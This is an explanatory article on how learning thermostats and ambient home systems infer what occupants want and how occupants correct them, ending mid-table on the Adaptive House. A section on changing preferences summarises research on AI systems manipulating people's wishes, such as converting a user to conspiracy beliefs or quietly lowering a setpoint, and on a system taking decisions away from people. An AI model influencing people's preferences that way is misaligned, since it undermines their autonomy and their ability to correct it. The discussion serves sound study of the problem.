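# How ambient AI systems infer what occupants want, and how occupants correct them

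## What it means for a room to act without being told

An ambient system senses what people do in a home or other building and changes their surroundings without waiting for a command. It may run the heating, lights, blinds, some appliances, or all of these. An occupant is anyone whose surroundings the system changes, including children, lodgers, guests, office workers and hospital patients as well as the owner. The account holder is whoever installed the system and controls its settings, usually an occupant but sometimes a landlord or employer. Other occupants can therefore live with settings they did not choose and may never have seen.

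The everyday phrase "smart home" covers much more than this. *From Today's Augmented Houses to Tomorrow's Smart Homes* (Mennicken, Vermeulen and Huang, 2014) notes that many people call a home smart if they can switch its devices on and off remotely, even if nothing in it is automatic. Companies often use the word for anything programmable. Researchers tend to reserve it for homes that adapt to their occupants, for instance by predicting when someone will be in and heating the rooms accordingly.

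### One thermostat, from sensing to learning

A learning thermostat goes through the whole cycle in one small device. The best-documented example is from Nest Labs, which Google bought in 2014. The thermostat records each turn of its ring and each change in the phone app, and a motion sensor detects people who walk past. The current model also uses a phone's location, according to Google's *Use Smart Schedule on your Nest Learning Thermostat (4th gen)*.

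The software uses these traces to form an inferred preference, an estimate of what an occupant wants based on behaviour rather than a statement. Nest Labs' *Enhanced Auto-Schedule* (2014), a white paper on a redesign of the learning software, explains that every interaction is treated as a message about the temperature someone prefers at that time on that day of the week. In early trials, the company had also turned the heating down to temperatures people had never set, assuming that they wanted to save energy. People disliked this, and the company concluded that the software should not choose a temperature the customer had not selected.

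The system then turns the estimate into a setpoint, a target value for the system to maintain, such as 21 °C or a lamp at half brightness. Maintaining it also requires inferences about the building. According to Google's guide to the earlier models, a thermostat scheduled to reach 21 °C at seven in the morning may start heating at six, depending on the weather and how quickly the home has warmed up before. When sensor readings suggest that nobody is in, the thermostat can switch to an energy-saving temperature instead of following the schedule.

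The occupant then responds with either an override or silence. An override is a manual change that reverses or adjusts something the system did, such as turning the bedroom back to 18 °C after the system warms it to 21 °C at seven. Silence is the absence of an override. If nobody touches the thermostat, the software treats this as a sign of satisfaction, as Nest Labs states explicitly. This is the boldest assumption in the cycle, since the person in the bedroom may be asleep or may believe that the thermostat is someone else's responsibility.

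How much one response changes depends on when it comes. On the first day a single choice goes straight into the schedule. After about a week the thermostat needs at least two similar changes, but it then generalises widely. Google lists the patterns:

| Same change made on | What the thermostat alters |
|---|---|
| Monday and Tuesday | every weekday |
| two Mondays running | every Monday |
| Saturday and Sunday | every weekend day |
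| Friday and Saturday | all seven days |

Nest Labs describes a case in which this kind of learning worked as intended. A customer who installed the thermostat in mid-December liked 72 °F (about 22 °C) at nine in the morning, but some weeks later began turning it down to 69 °F. The redesigned software lowered the nine o'clock setpoint to match, whereas the older version would have missed the change.

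Ball and Callaghan (2012), in *Explorations of Autonomy*, divide the work of any intelligent room into sensing, processing, deciding and acting. They add "governance", their term for learning new actions and judging how well earlier ones worked. Without it, they argue, a room could not adapt to the person in it or to changing conditions.

### Commands, rules and inferences

Suppose the living room is at 19 °C and somebody wants it at 21 °C. The heating could come on in three different ways, which people often confuse.

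An occupant can tell a voice assistant to "set the living room to 21", and it does so. The system is still responding to a request even when it may have to work out much of what the occupant means. *SMH-Bench* (2026), a test of agents (programs in which a language model operates devices), has the agent act at once if the request points to a single device and setting, and otherwise reply with one clarifying sentence.

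Or the occupant can write a rule in advance, such as "if the room is occupied after six, heat it to 21". The occupant has then already stated the wish and chosen the trigger, though the rule is easy to mistake for inference because nobody gives a command when it runs. The plain Nest Thermostat belongs in this group. According to Google's *Change the temperature to update the thermostat schedule*, it lacks the learning feature and runs a schedule that the user can edit.

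In the remaining design, nobody asks for heat or writes down an instruction. The system heats the room because it has a record of somebody choosing 21 °C on earlier evenings.

On an earlier Nest thermostat with learning turned off, turning the ring to 21°C holds that temperature until the next scheduled change. Someone could do this every evening for a month without changing the schedule. With learning turned on, the thermostat follows the same instruction for this evening but also uses it as evidence about future evenings, even though the person may have had only this one in mind.

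Ambient systems infer what occupants want because writing rules is demanding. Ball and Callaghan point out that a home that runs on its user's rules is limited by that user's creativity, willingness and ability, and that some people are too busy, too unsure of themselves or physically unable to write them. Nest Labs, a thermostat maker, similarly argued that many owners of programmable thermostats never enter a schedule, or end up leaving the device on "hold".

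One objection to a room acting without being told is that its occupants lose control. Ball and Callaghan report that many researchers want tight limits on autonomous software in the home, partly from fear of constant monitoring and partly because arranging one's own home is a creative act that people may not want to give up. There is also a logical gap between habits and preferences, which *User Preferences in Intelligent Environments* (2019) treats as distinct. Habits can inform an estimate of what someone values, such as health, comfort or money, but can't replace that estimate. For example, someone who always sits in a cold kitchen may like it cold or may be worried about the heating bill.

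### From Weiser to language models

Mark Weiser's 1991 article *The Computer for the 21st Century* describes work at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center towards rooms with hundreds of computers, so ordinary that people would use them without noticing. Weiser thought this needed no revolution in artificial intelligence, because a computer that can merely identify the room it is in can already adapt its behaviour in significant ways. The article includes a short story about a woman called Sal, whose alarm clock detects the restless rolling that comes before she wakes and asks, "Coffee?" She mumbles yes. The question is a guess based on her behaviour, and no coffee is made until she answers.

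Researchers then built places to test these ideas. Mennicken and colleagues name the Aware Home and MIT's house_n, which came close to real dwellings, and the Adaptive House, Michael Mozer's own home, which he fitted with sensors and automatic controls. The University of Essex had the iDorm, a student room, and later the iSpace, a two-bedroom flat. In 2014, Mennicken and colleagues judged that living in technologically augmented homes had so far added a lot of complexity for limited benefit. They also complained that most evaluation still took place in laboratories.

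By then, shops were selling products that inferred what occupants wanted. The first mass-market learning thermostat, the Nest, came out in October 2011 and did one narrow job. Language models have since let homes respond to a wider range of things. In October 2025 Google introduced Gemini for Home to replace Google Assistant on speakers and displays (Akella, 2025, *Gemini for Home*). In September 2026 it opened its home platform to other companies' agents (Tom's Guide, *Google just made a huge smart home move*).

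Much ambient AI still responds to commands, only faster and more fluently. The November 2026 update to Gemini for Home sped up common voice commands, according to Keverenge's *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats, and fixes for follow-up* (2026). Research has moved further towards systems that act unprompted. *ProAgent* (2025) describes "proactive" agents, which anticipate a need and start helping without an explicit request. In the simulated home of *HomeLoop* (2026), an event such as a smoke alarm triggers the agent.

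### How far a system may go alone

Sal's alarm clock asked before making coffee. It could instead have made the coffee and told her, or made it without telling her. Engineers have a standard way of describing such differences. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a framework for deciding which functions to automate and to what extent. It includes a ten-step scale based on earlier work by Sheridan and Verplank. For a home, four levels of autonomy cover the differences an occupant would notice: suggest, ask first, act and notify, and act silently.

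| Step | What the computer does | Autonomy level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | offers no help | none |
| 2 | offers a complete set of options | suggest |
| 3 | narrows the options to a few | suggest |
| 4 | suggests one option | suggest |
| 5 | carries out its suggestion if the person approves | ask first |
| 6 | allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | act and notify |
| 7 | acts, then always informs the person | act and notify |
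| 8 | acts, and informs the person only if asked | act silently |
| 9 | acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | act silently |
| 10 | decides everything and ignores the person | act silently |

For example, a system that only suggests might send a message that the room will stay cooler with the blinds down, and leave the occupant to lower them. One that asks first lowers them after the occupant says yes. One that acts and notifies lowers them and tells the occupant, and one that acts silently lowers them without telling the occupant.

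Step 6 is hard to classify because "Lowering the blinds in thirty seconds" resembles a question. It is closer to acting and notifying than to asking, since the blinds come down unless somebody objects, and silence counts as consent even if the occupant is in the shower. Step 10 is more extreme than most home automation, since even a thermostat that sends no messages can normally be set by its dial.

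The current Nest lets users choose between three levels, "Automatic", "Suggestions" and "Off". On "Automatic", it changes the schedule and sends a notification. On "Suggestions", it proposes a change for someone to accept or reject. Google delivers these messages through its Home app, so a lodger without the app may well experience "act and notify" as "act silently".

A single level rarely describes a whole system. Parasuraman and colleagues applied the scale separately to four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A thermostat set to "Suggestions", for example, asks before it changes the schedule but not before its sensor detects someone in the hall. Ball and Callaghan reduced the scale to four levels based on who writes the rules. At the highest level, the software writes and revises rules by itself. At the next, it needs the user's confirmation.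 At the third, the user writes the rules and can ask for suggestions, and at the lowest, the user works alone. These levels show whether anyone approved a rule, but not whether anyone is told when it runs, and people can hardly object to an action they do not know about.

The right level of autonomy depends on how serious a mistake would be. In Ball and Callaghan's summary of the framework, a computer should not make a decision alone if an error would have very serious consequences, unless the computer is very reliable. A lamp can therefore be given more autonomy than a cooker. They also repeat a warning that people who hand decisions to a machine may lose track of what it is doing and fail to catch its errors. Ambient systems have a further problem, because someone who has stopped paying attention won't override the system, and the software may treat the lack of overrides as approval.

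### When the guess is wrong

A false alarm is an action nobody wanted, such as a hall light coming on at full brightness as a parent carries a sleeping baby past the sensor. A miss is a failure to act when somebody wanted action, such as the same light staying off while a grandfather crosses the hall at three in the morning. Designers can often reduce one by accepting more of the other. If the light needs less evidence before it comes on, it will stay off for the grandfather less often but wake the baby more often. The right balance depends on the setting. *User Preferences in Intelligent Environments* contrasts healthcare, where a missed opportunity to help can be fatal, with a reminder during an important meeting, which is merely unwelcome.

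A miss usually gives the system less to learn from than a false alarm does. After a false alarm, the parent tends to override the system by hitting the switch, and the system can learn from that. After a miss, there is no action to reverse. The grandfather may find the switch by hand, which is at least some evidence, or he may walk on in the dark and leave no sign that he wanted anything.

A system should not learn a lasting preference from a response with a temporary cause, however clear the response is. Someone at home with flu might turn the heating up on Monday and again on Tuesday. Under the rules for the earlier Nest models, that is enough to change the schedule for every weekday. Mennicken and colleagues wanted homes that support people's chosen ways of living and still cope with "irrational" departures from them. This is hard for a thermostat because it detects the same two adjustments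 whether the cause is flu or a change of taste.

Any household or workplace with such a system has three practical questions to answer, whether or not anyone raises them.

The account holder agreed to the sensors and the automatic changes, but a guest or a child may not have known there was anything to agree to. Weiser already saw privacy as perhaps the key social issue, because every room would contain hundreds of networked computers able to sense the people near them.

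People who share a room may want different things from it. Mennicken and colleagues imagine parents who want to save energy and children who want as much comfort as possible, but the room can have only one temperature. *User Preferences in Intelligent Environments* proposes giving each person a priority that varies with the context, so that an elderly relative's wishes would weigh more while that relative is in the room, though somebody still has to set the priorities.

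Occupants can correct a wrong guess by turning the thermostat's ring, though the software may not learn what they intended, or by rejecting a suggestion, if the messages reach them. The current Nest also has a reset for learned preferences, which Google recommends when a routine changes significantly. The reset erases correct guesses as well as wrong ones and cannot be undone.

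## Theory: what behaviour can and cannot reveal about wishes

A thermostat can record that somebody turned it down at ten past eight, but not why. To infer the wish behind that action, the software needs a model of how wishes lead to actions, which it uses to reason back from the action to the wish. Most of the theory comes from research on robots and on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want. Little of it mentions heating, but it applies easily to thermostats because overriding one is also a choice.

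### From a wish to an action

The usual starting point is the noisy-choice model, also called Boltzmann rationality after a formula in physics. It gives each option a utility, a number for how much the person values the outcome, and makes better options more likely without making them certain:

P(option) ∝ exp(β × utility of the option)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing each option's value by the total for all the options gives the actual probabilities.

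Suppose an occupant can turn the heating down or leave it alone, and a cooler room is worth one unit more to them. If β is 0, they choose at random and turn it down half the time. They turn it down 73% of the time at β = 1 and 95% of the time at β = 3. As β grows without limit, this percentage approaches 100%.

β measures how reliably someone picks what they value. Using it means assuming that mistakes are random and rarer when more is at stake. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) derive the formula for a person who settles for an outcome that is good enough on average. The further that person's choices may fall short of the best option, the lower β is.

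*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that people depart from their best option in systematic ways, for instance because of how a choice is framed, or because a loss weighs more with them than an equal gain. False beliefs can also mislead them. Someone might turn the thermostat to 28 °C every winter morning because they wrongly believe the room will warm up faster. The noisy-choice model does not account for false beliefs, so software built on it would count each morning as further evidence that the person likes 28 °C.

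The model also needs a correct list of options. Suppose an occupant is indifferent between turning the heating down and leaving it, so each has a probability of one half. If the designer adds an app button that also turns the heating down, and counts it as a third option, the formula gives each option a probability of one third. It then predicts that the occupant will turn the heating down two-thirds of the time, although their preferences have not changed. Jeon and colleagues warn that software, which usually has to guess which options a person was choosing from, can infer the wrong wish if it guesses wrong.

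### Running the model backwards

Reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which scores each situation, and looks for behaviour that earns a high total. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour, assumes it is the best possible, and looks for the reward function behind it. Ng and Russell (2000) recognised in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, one of the first papers on the problem, that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A function that scores every situation zero, for example, fits any behaviour, because all behaviour then earns the same total. As a rule of thumb, they chose the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin, though this is not necessarily the true one.

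People also leave evidence of what they want when nobody is watching. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, proposed that a robot can learn from the state of a room when it arrives, because the people there have already arranged it to suit themselves. Their main example is an unbroken vase in the middle of the floor. Somebody must have been walking round it, so the robot should too, even if nobody tells it to.

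Their algorithm considers how the person could have acted before the robot arrived, and favours reward functions that make the present state of the room likely. In small simulated grids, the robot avoided the vase. When there were already two apples in a basket and the robot had no instructions, it picked more apples. In another test, a toy train was running and one of two batteries was gone, and the robot put the remaining battery in the train.

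The method failed with a vase that stood far from the person's route. She had never needed to avoid that vase, so its survival was no evidence of what she wanted, and the robot walked over it. Likewise, an untouched setpoint is evidence of a wish only if somebody had a reason and an opportunity to change it.

How long people have lived in a room also matters. The longer a vase has survived where people walk, the more likely somebody cares about it. More time weakens the evidence that someone wanted the apples, since a person who picked only two in a long time can't have wanted them much. A system installed in the first week of a tenancy should therefore draw different conclusions from the same room than one installed after twenty years.

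Shah and colleagues admit that their assumptions were unrealistic, since they gave the algorithm full knowledge of how its small grid world worked and chose the relevant features by hand. A follow-up paper, *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, states that simulating every possible past is feasible only in such grids, and uses learned features for more complex tasks.

Jeon and colleagues offer a method that covers all these kinds of evidence. It involves listing the options the person had, including any that nobody stated, and working out what the robot would have done after each. If someone switches a robot off when they could have let it finish what it was doing, the robot can conclude that they preferred it to stop. Likewise, someone who turns the heating down at eight has preferred a cooler evening to the one the system had planned. The kind of response is also informative. Someone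 who switches the whole system off at the wall, when they could have turned the ring, has probably rejected more than the temperature.

### Three evenings and a guest

An occupant who turns the heating down one evening may have started to prefer cooler evenings, or the oven may have been on for three hours. The following numbers are invented, but the method, Bayes' rule, is standard. It multiplies the prior probability of each explanation by the probability that the occupant would turn the heating down if that explanation were true.

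Suppose a lasting change of taste has a prior probability of 0.1 and would lead the occupant to override the system on 90% of evenings, while chance causes have a prior of 0.9 and would lead to an override on 15% of evenings. After one override, the probability of a lasting change is (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.15) = 0.40. Each further evening with an override multiplies the odds by six, so the probability reaches 0.80 after two evenings in a row and 0.96 after three.

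A third possible explanation is that a guest who likes cool rooms is staying for the week. The guest would turn the heating down on 90% of evenings, just as an occupant with a new taste would. We give this explanation a prior of 0.05 and reduce the prior for chance to 0.85.

| Evenings in a row with an override | Lasting change, no guest considered | Lasting change, guest considered | Guest |
|---|---|---|---|
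| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| 7 | over 0.999 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

Chance soon becomes a very unlikely explanation. A lasting change remains exactly twice as likely as a guest, as it was before the first evening, because each override multiplies the weight of both explanations by 0.9. Overrides alone therefore cannot distinguish the two during the visit.

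The eighth evening can help distinguish a lasting change from the effect of the guest's visit. If the guest was the reason for the earlier overrides and has now gone, overrides should fall back to 15% of evenings. If nobody touches the thermostat that evening, the probability of a lasting change falls from 0.67 to 0.19, while another override raises it to 0.92.

The other way to find out is to ask, though the wording matters. The guest and an occupant with a new taste would both say yes to "Do you like it cooler in the evening?", so the answer wouldn't distinguish them. "Should the heating stay lower from now on?" should get different answers. Jeon and colleagues apply the same principle to choosing between kinds of feedback, by requesting whichever kind is expected to give the most information, allowing for drawbacks such as the time it takes people. In their experiments, demonstrations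 were most useful early on, when the robot knew little, and comparisons between two options became more useful later.

The version without a guest wrongly counted each evening as independent evidence. Jeon and colleagues' formula for combining observations also multiplies their probabilities, on the stated condition that the observations are independent given the person's wishes. One guest can cause seven overrides, so the seven together provide little more evidence than one. A heatwave or a bout of flu breaks the condition in the same way. The earlier Nest models changed the schedule after two matching adjustments. With the numbers used here, the probability at that point is 0.80 if guests are ignored and 0.58 if they are included.

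### Why the same behaviour fits many wishes

No amount of watching can separate what a person wants from how they act on it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split the source of a person's behaviour into a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a "planner", which is how they turn wants into actions, including all their biases and blind spots. An observer sees only the behaviour the two produce together.

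Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. Even then, any reward function fits the behaviour, given a suitable planner. They prove this in one line by choosing a planner that produces the same behaviour no matter what the person wants. Drawing on an earlier theorem, they add that whatever a system does on the person's behalf, its actions are at least half as bad as the worst it could have done under some reward function.

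Scientists normally deal with such an excess of explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and find that this makes matters worse. Three absurd explanations are among the simplest for any behaviour:

- The person wants nothing and acts from blind habit.
- The person wants precisely whatever they do, and does it perfectly.
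- The person wants the opposite of what they do, and is perfectly bad at getting it.

A believable account of someone's behaviour has to describe their particular wishes and weaknesses, such as how far an irrelevant number sways their idea of a fair price, and why it does so more for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that this always takes a longer program than the simplest accounts need. They do show that, in any reasonable programming language, each believable account has an equally simple counterpart with both the wishes and the planning reversed.

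The noisy-choice formula has the same ambiguity. β and utility appear only multiplied together, so changing the sign of both leaves every prediction unchanged. The formula can also predict the same behaviour for a careful person with a mild preference as for a careless person with a strong one.

No thermostat maker will assume that its customers want to be uncomfortable, so the ambiguity that matters in a home is between sensible explanations of the same behaviour. Suppose a living room stays at 19 °C all winter and one occupant never changes the setting.

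| Why they leave it at 19 °C | What they would like | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| They like it | 19 °C | nothing changes when cost, access or company does |
| They pay the bill | a warmer room, if it cost less | somebody else starts paying |
| They cannot reach the app | a warmer room | they get a dial on the wall |
| They fear an argument | a warmer room | the other person goes away for a week |

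The thermostat's record is the same in all four cases, but the best response differs. The person who pays the bill might welcome heating at a cheaper hour, while the person without the app needs a way to control the system.

Even the evidence in the last column depends on an assumption. If the occupant turns the heating up once their partner has gone away, they may have wanted a warmer room all along, or they may feel colder alone in the house. Choosing the first explanation means assuming that fear had been distorting their choices, and the temperature record can't establish that.

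### What silence is worth

Jeon and colleagues' recipe gives a reason to count silence as evidence, because an occupant who could have turned the ring and did not has, in effect, chosen the evening the system planned. But an occupant who was asleep, had no app or expected a quarrel did not really have that choice.

In a second invented example, there is an even chance that an occupant is content with 19 °C, and contented people never touch the thermostat. If people who dislike 19 °C override it on 90% of evenings, one evening without an override would raise the probability that the occupant is content from 0.50 to 0.91, and a second would raise it to 0.99.

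Suppose that half of the people who dislike it would never override it, for whatever reason. One silent evening then raises the probability only to 0.65, and a silent year only to 0.67. After a few evenings, the remaining possibilities are that the occupant is content or that they dislike it but will never override it, and more silence cannot distinguish between the two. Software that ignores the second possibility will be almost certain within a few evenings that the occupant is content, even though a year of silence would not justify that conclusion.

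Silence is therefore stronger evidence of satisfaction when an unhappy occupant could easily have objected. A dial that everyone can reach and feels free to use makes correction easier and silence better evidence. Whether silence also counts as permission is a question of consent rather than inference.

### What narrows the field

Armstrong and Mindermann think inference is still possible despite their result. People judge one another's wishes all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions", because they concern what counts as reasonable behaviour and cannot come from observation alone.

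Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker game in which Alice, holding a strong hand, calls Bob's bet. She may have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, and want the money. Or she may have judged from Bob's confidence that he will win, and want to flatter him by losing. She makes the same call in both cases, so the call doesn't reveal which she wants. Knowing how she reached her decision would reveal it, if one could be sure what the steps in her reasoning meant. In practice, most people would watch what Alice does on other occasions, but Armstrong and Mindermann note that this already relies on many normative assumptions.

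The assumptions needed to interpret how people use a thermostat can be modest: someone who walks over and turns it down wants the room cooler at that moment, people generally prefer comfort to discomfort, and someone who cannot reach the controls has not endorsed the settings. These assumptions rule out absurd explanations of what occupants do, and asking them a question or two may rule out several plausible ones.

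But an answer is also behaviour, and interpreting it requires a separate assumption. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) notes that people may not report their preferences honestly and that the wording of a question can influence their answers. An occupant who fears an argument about the heating may well say that 19 °C is fine, especially if their partner can read the reply. It is more reasonable to expect a candid answer to "Is this just for this week?" than to "Are you happy with the temperature?"

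This reply to the impossibility result seems to me too strong to dismiss on practical grounds, since

 no designer works without assumptions in the first place. The theorem still explains why the choice of assumptions matters: more data will not expose a bad one, and may only make the system more confident in its mistake.

### When to act, ask or leave things alone

A system needs more than a probability to decide what to do. Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, developed a rule for this decision using LookOut, an email assistant at Microsoft Research. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked the user, or filled in a calendar entry, whichever had the highest expected utility. Mutlu still presents this as the foundational framework for proactive systems in teaching slides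 on interaction design.

The rule is easiest to follow in terms of costs. Let p be the probability that the occupant wants the action. Suppose a false alarm costs 4, a miss costs 1, a question costs 0.5 and a correct decision costs nothing. The expected costs are then:

- acting: 4 × (1 − p)
- refraining: 1 × p
- asking: 0.5

Refraining has a lower expected loss than asking when p is below 0.5. Acting has a lower expected loss than asking when 4 × (1 − p) is below 0.5, which means p is above 0.875. Between those two values, the system should ask. If it cannot ask, it should switch from refraining to acting at p = 0.8.

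Some false alarms are much worse, such as turning down the heating in a frail person's bedroom. If such a false alarm has a penalty of 40, the system should act only when 40 × (1 − p) is below 0.5, so p must exceed 0.9875. It should still start asking at p = 0.5.

For the evenings above, with a false-alarm penalty of 4 and no allowance for a guest, the system should do nothing after one override (probability 0.40), ask after two (0.80) and lower the schedule by itself after three (0.96). If the designer allows for a guest, the probability never exceeds 0.67 during the visit, so the system should ask from the second evening and never act alone that week. With a penalty of 40, it should wait for a fourth evening before acting alone, even if guests are impossible.

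A flat cost of 0.5 for a question assumes that an answer always comes, comes in time and is correct. It also assumes that a question is equally annoying whether or not the person wanted the action, whereas Horvitz allows the two cases to differ. Wrong answers narrow the range in which asking makes sense:

| Cost of a false alarm | Wrong answers | Refrain below | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | none | 0.50 | 0.875 |
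| 40 | none | 0.50 | 0.9875 |
| 4 | one in ten | 0.69 | 0.84 |

With a false alarm costing 4, asking is never worthwhile if more than about 19% of the answers are wrong.

When a user did not answer, LookOut waited for a time that depended on how likely the user was to want help, then made an apologetic gesture and disappeared rather than taking silence as a yes.

The utilities assigned to errors are the weakest part of the calculation, because they vary with the situation and somebody has to supply them. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action is worse when the user is concentrating on another task, and that failing to act when help is wanted is worse when the user is in a hurry. LookOut let users set the utilities or the thresholds themselves.

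Horvitz also recommends doing less when unsure. If LookOut could not identify the day of a meeting, it displayed the whole week. A heating system could lower the temperature by one degree instead of three. A wrong guess would then do less harm, so the system could justifiably act when it is less certain.

### Wishes that the system itself changes

So far we have assumed that an occupant's wishes are fixed, but the system can change them. Suppose an occupant likes 21 °C, and an energy-saving system lowers the evening setpoint by a quarter of a degree each week. By spring she finds 19 °C comfortable and 21 °C stuffy, and she has stopped overriding the system. Its estimate of her preference is now correct, but partly because it changed what she wants.

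*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models actions that can change both the world and the way a person evaluates it. In one example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he became a believer. Showing him the first one scores −100 by his present standards, and each later one scores +100 by his new standards. A system that maximises the sum of these scores will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

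They compare eight ways to define what such a system should aim for, and find a serious weakness in each.

| Aim | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | the person at each moment | it can pay to make people easier to please |
| Final reward | the person at the end | earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | the person at the start | it can lock in wishes they have since abandoned |
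| Natural shifts | the person as they would have become without the system | it gives up on helpful change, and bad influence remains possible |
| Constrained real-time reward | the person at each moment, with no influence allowed | often the system can do almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | the person now, ignoring the future | quick forms of influence, such as clickbait, remain |
| Privileged reward | whichever version of the person the designer considers correct | somebody has to choose that version |
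| ParetoUD | every version of the person, all of whom must find the system at least as good as none | often the system can do nothing |

In the cooling living room, the real-time aim could favour the gradual change if enough comfortable evenings followed the chilly ones. The initial aim would keep the room at 21 °C even after the woman had come to dislike it. ParetoUD would forbid the change because, when she still liked 21 °C, she would have preferred no system at all.

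Two obvious remedies are not enough. Planning less far ahead rules out slow influence, but a system that looks only one step ahead will still choose clickbait, because the loss of trust comes later. Regularly updating the system's estimate of what a person wants may not help either, because someone whose wishes have changed may confirm the new ones, as when an occupant who has got used to 19 °C asks for that temperature.

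The mathematics also cannot distinguish welcome from unwelcome influence. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same equations, given a different story, can make the influence seem desirable. The woman in the living room might be glad of her lower bills or angry to learn what had happened. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes a similar argument about preferences in general. Interaction with a system helps form people's preferences, so a system that merely satisfies them may be respecting people or shaping what they want. In a home, a falling number of overrides could therefore mean that the system is guessing better, or that the occupants have adapted or given up.

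Armstrong and Mindermann describe a more drastic possibility. A system that maximises people's inferred wishes has a reason to take decisions away from them if their own choices serve those wishes badly.

Carroll and colleagues are nevertheless cautiously optimistic. People help friends whose wishes change, in ways that both find acceptable, without a theory of whose wishes count. Designers can also block particular kinds of influence. Nest Labs' rule against choosing a temperature the customer had never selected would have stopped the slide towards 19 °C, but some energy savings would have been lost.

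### Whether preferences are the right target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to satisfying preferences as an aim. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and may have no settled view of how much comfort a given saving is worth. People may also have preferences that nobody should act on. They propose that an AI system should instead follow standards suited to its social role, which everyone affected should negotiate and agree on. For a heating system, one such standard might be that a baby's room stays within a safe range, whatever preferences the system infers from past overrides.

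One reply to their objection is that they themselves accept learning a reward function for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade one value off against another. Setting the temperature of one person's bedroom is close to such a task, but running a whole household is not. Their objection therefore applies more strongly to a language-model agent that controls the locks, the cooker and the heating than to a thermostat.

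Another reply is that standards do not remove the need to guess. The system cannot turn "keep the room comfortable" into a temperature without some idea of who is in the room and what they like. *User Preferences in Intelligent Environments* suggests a compromise in which occupants rank broad concerns, such as health, comfort and finances, and the system scores how each service affects those concerns in each context. Switching on a light might score +3 for safety and −1 for finances. This makes the values explicit, but somebody still has to supply the scores, and according to the article, asking too much of users can cancel out the benefit.

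The same home can also use standards and inference for different purposes. A family could agree that the grandmother's bedroom must never fall below 18 °C, and no pattern of overrides would change that minimum. The system would still have to infer whether she prefers 19 °C or 22 °C.

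## Experiments by people who lived in a learning home

In the 1990s Michael Mozer, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado, lived in the Adaptive House, whose software learned how to set the lights by assigning a monetary cost to his annoyance and weighing it against the cost of electricity. A few years later, researchers at the University of Essex took turns sleeping in the iDorm, a student room whose software generated its own rules from the occupant's behaviour. Few other experiments had let people live with an ambient system's inferences for days or months, and both projects reported their methods in enough detail to show exactly how the software interpreted an occupant's behaviour.

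### A schoolhouse that put a price on discomfort

The house opened in 1905 as a three-room school for the mining town of Marshall, near Boulder. A complete renovation in 1992 added nearly five miles of low-voltage wire for collecting sensor data. Mozer called the house's control software ACHE, for "adaptive control of home environments". His paper *The Neural Network House* (1998) lists what ACHE could detect in each room, including light, temperature, sound, motion, and whether doors and windows were open. ACHE could operate the furnace, the water heater, two electric heaters, six ceiling fans and 22 banks of lights, each with 16 intensity levels. The seven banks in the main room alone allowed about 268 million combinations.

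The occupant taught ACHE through ordinary light switches and thermostats, with no special interface. ACHE treated each adjustment as a sign that its setting had been wrong. *Lessons From An Adaptive House*, the slides of a later talk by Mozer, Dodier and colleagues, lists "Hide the interface" among its lessons.

ACHE could simply have copied the occupant's settings. Mozer rejected this because it would have ignored energy. If comfort were all that mattered, the heating could stay at 70 °F (21 °C) all day, and if energy were all that mattered, everything could stay off. ACHE therefore looked for the policy with the lowest expected average cost:

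J = expected long-run average of [d(x) + e(u)]

Here d(x) is the discomfort cost of the situation x, and e(u) is the energy cost of the decision u. For lighting, electricity cost 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, and each device the occupant adjusted by hand cost 1 cent.

These two prices determine how much energy the software will use to avoid an override. A 100-watt lamp uses 0.72 cents of electricity an hour, so making somebody reach for the switch once counted the same as leaving the lamp on for 83 minutes. The occupant's behaviour does not establish this exchange rate. Mozer explored two ways of setting it, one based on the working time a person loses when uncomfortable and the other on how much the occupants proved willing to pay for gas and electricity over several months.

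### How ACHE learned a light

Lights have to respond quickly, which suggested having ACHE make a decision about every 200 milliseconds. But if somebody turned up a lamp ten seconds after entering, ACHE would already have made 50 decisions, and it would be hard to tell which had prompted the correction. Mozer's team solved this by having ACHE decide only when something happened, such as a person entering a room or the daylight changing. ACHE then treated everything up to the next event as the result of that decision.

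Detecting entries was difficult because a motion sensor can't detect someone who is sitting still. ACHE therefore treated a room as occupied until it detected movement in an adjacent room that had been empty.

It learned through a method called Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how much each setting will cost in each situation. After every event the estimate moves towards the cost that actually followed:

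new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × cost

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much a single experience changes the estimate. General Q-learning also adds expected future costs. Lighting control doesn't need them because each decision can completely undo the previous one.

Mozer describes how this works when somebody starts using a room:

| Visit | What ACHE does | What the occupant does | What ACHE learns |
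|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | leaves the light off, the cheapest choice | switches it on | darkness costs more than a lit lamp |
| 2 | chooses the lowest intensity | turns it up | the lowest intensity is too dim |
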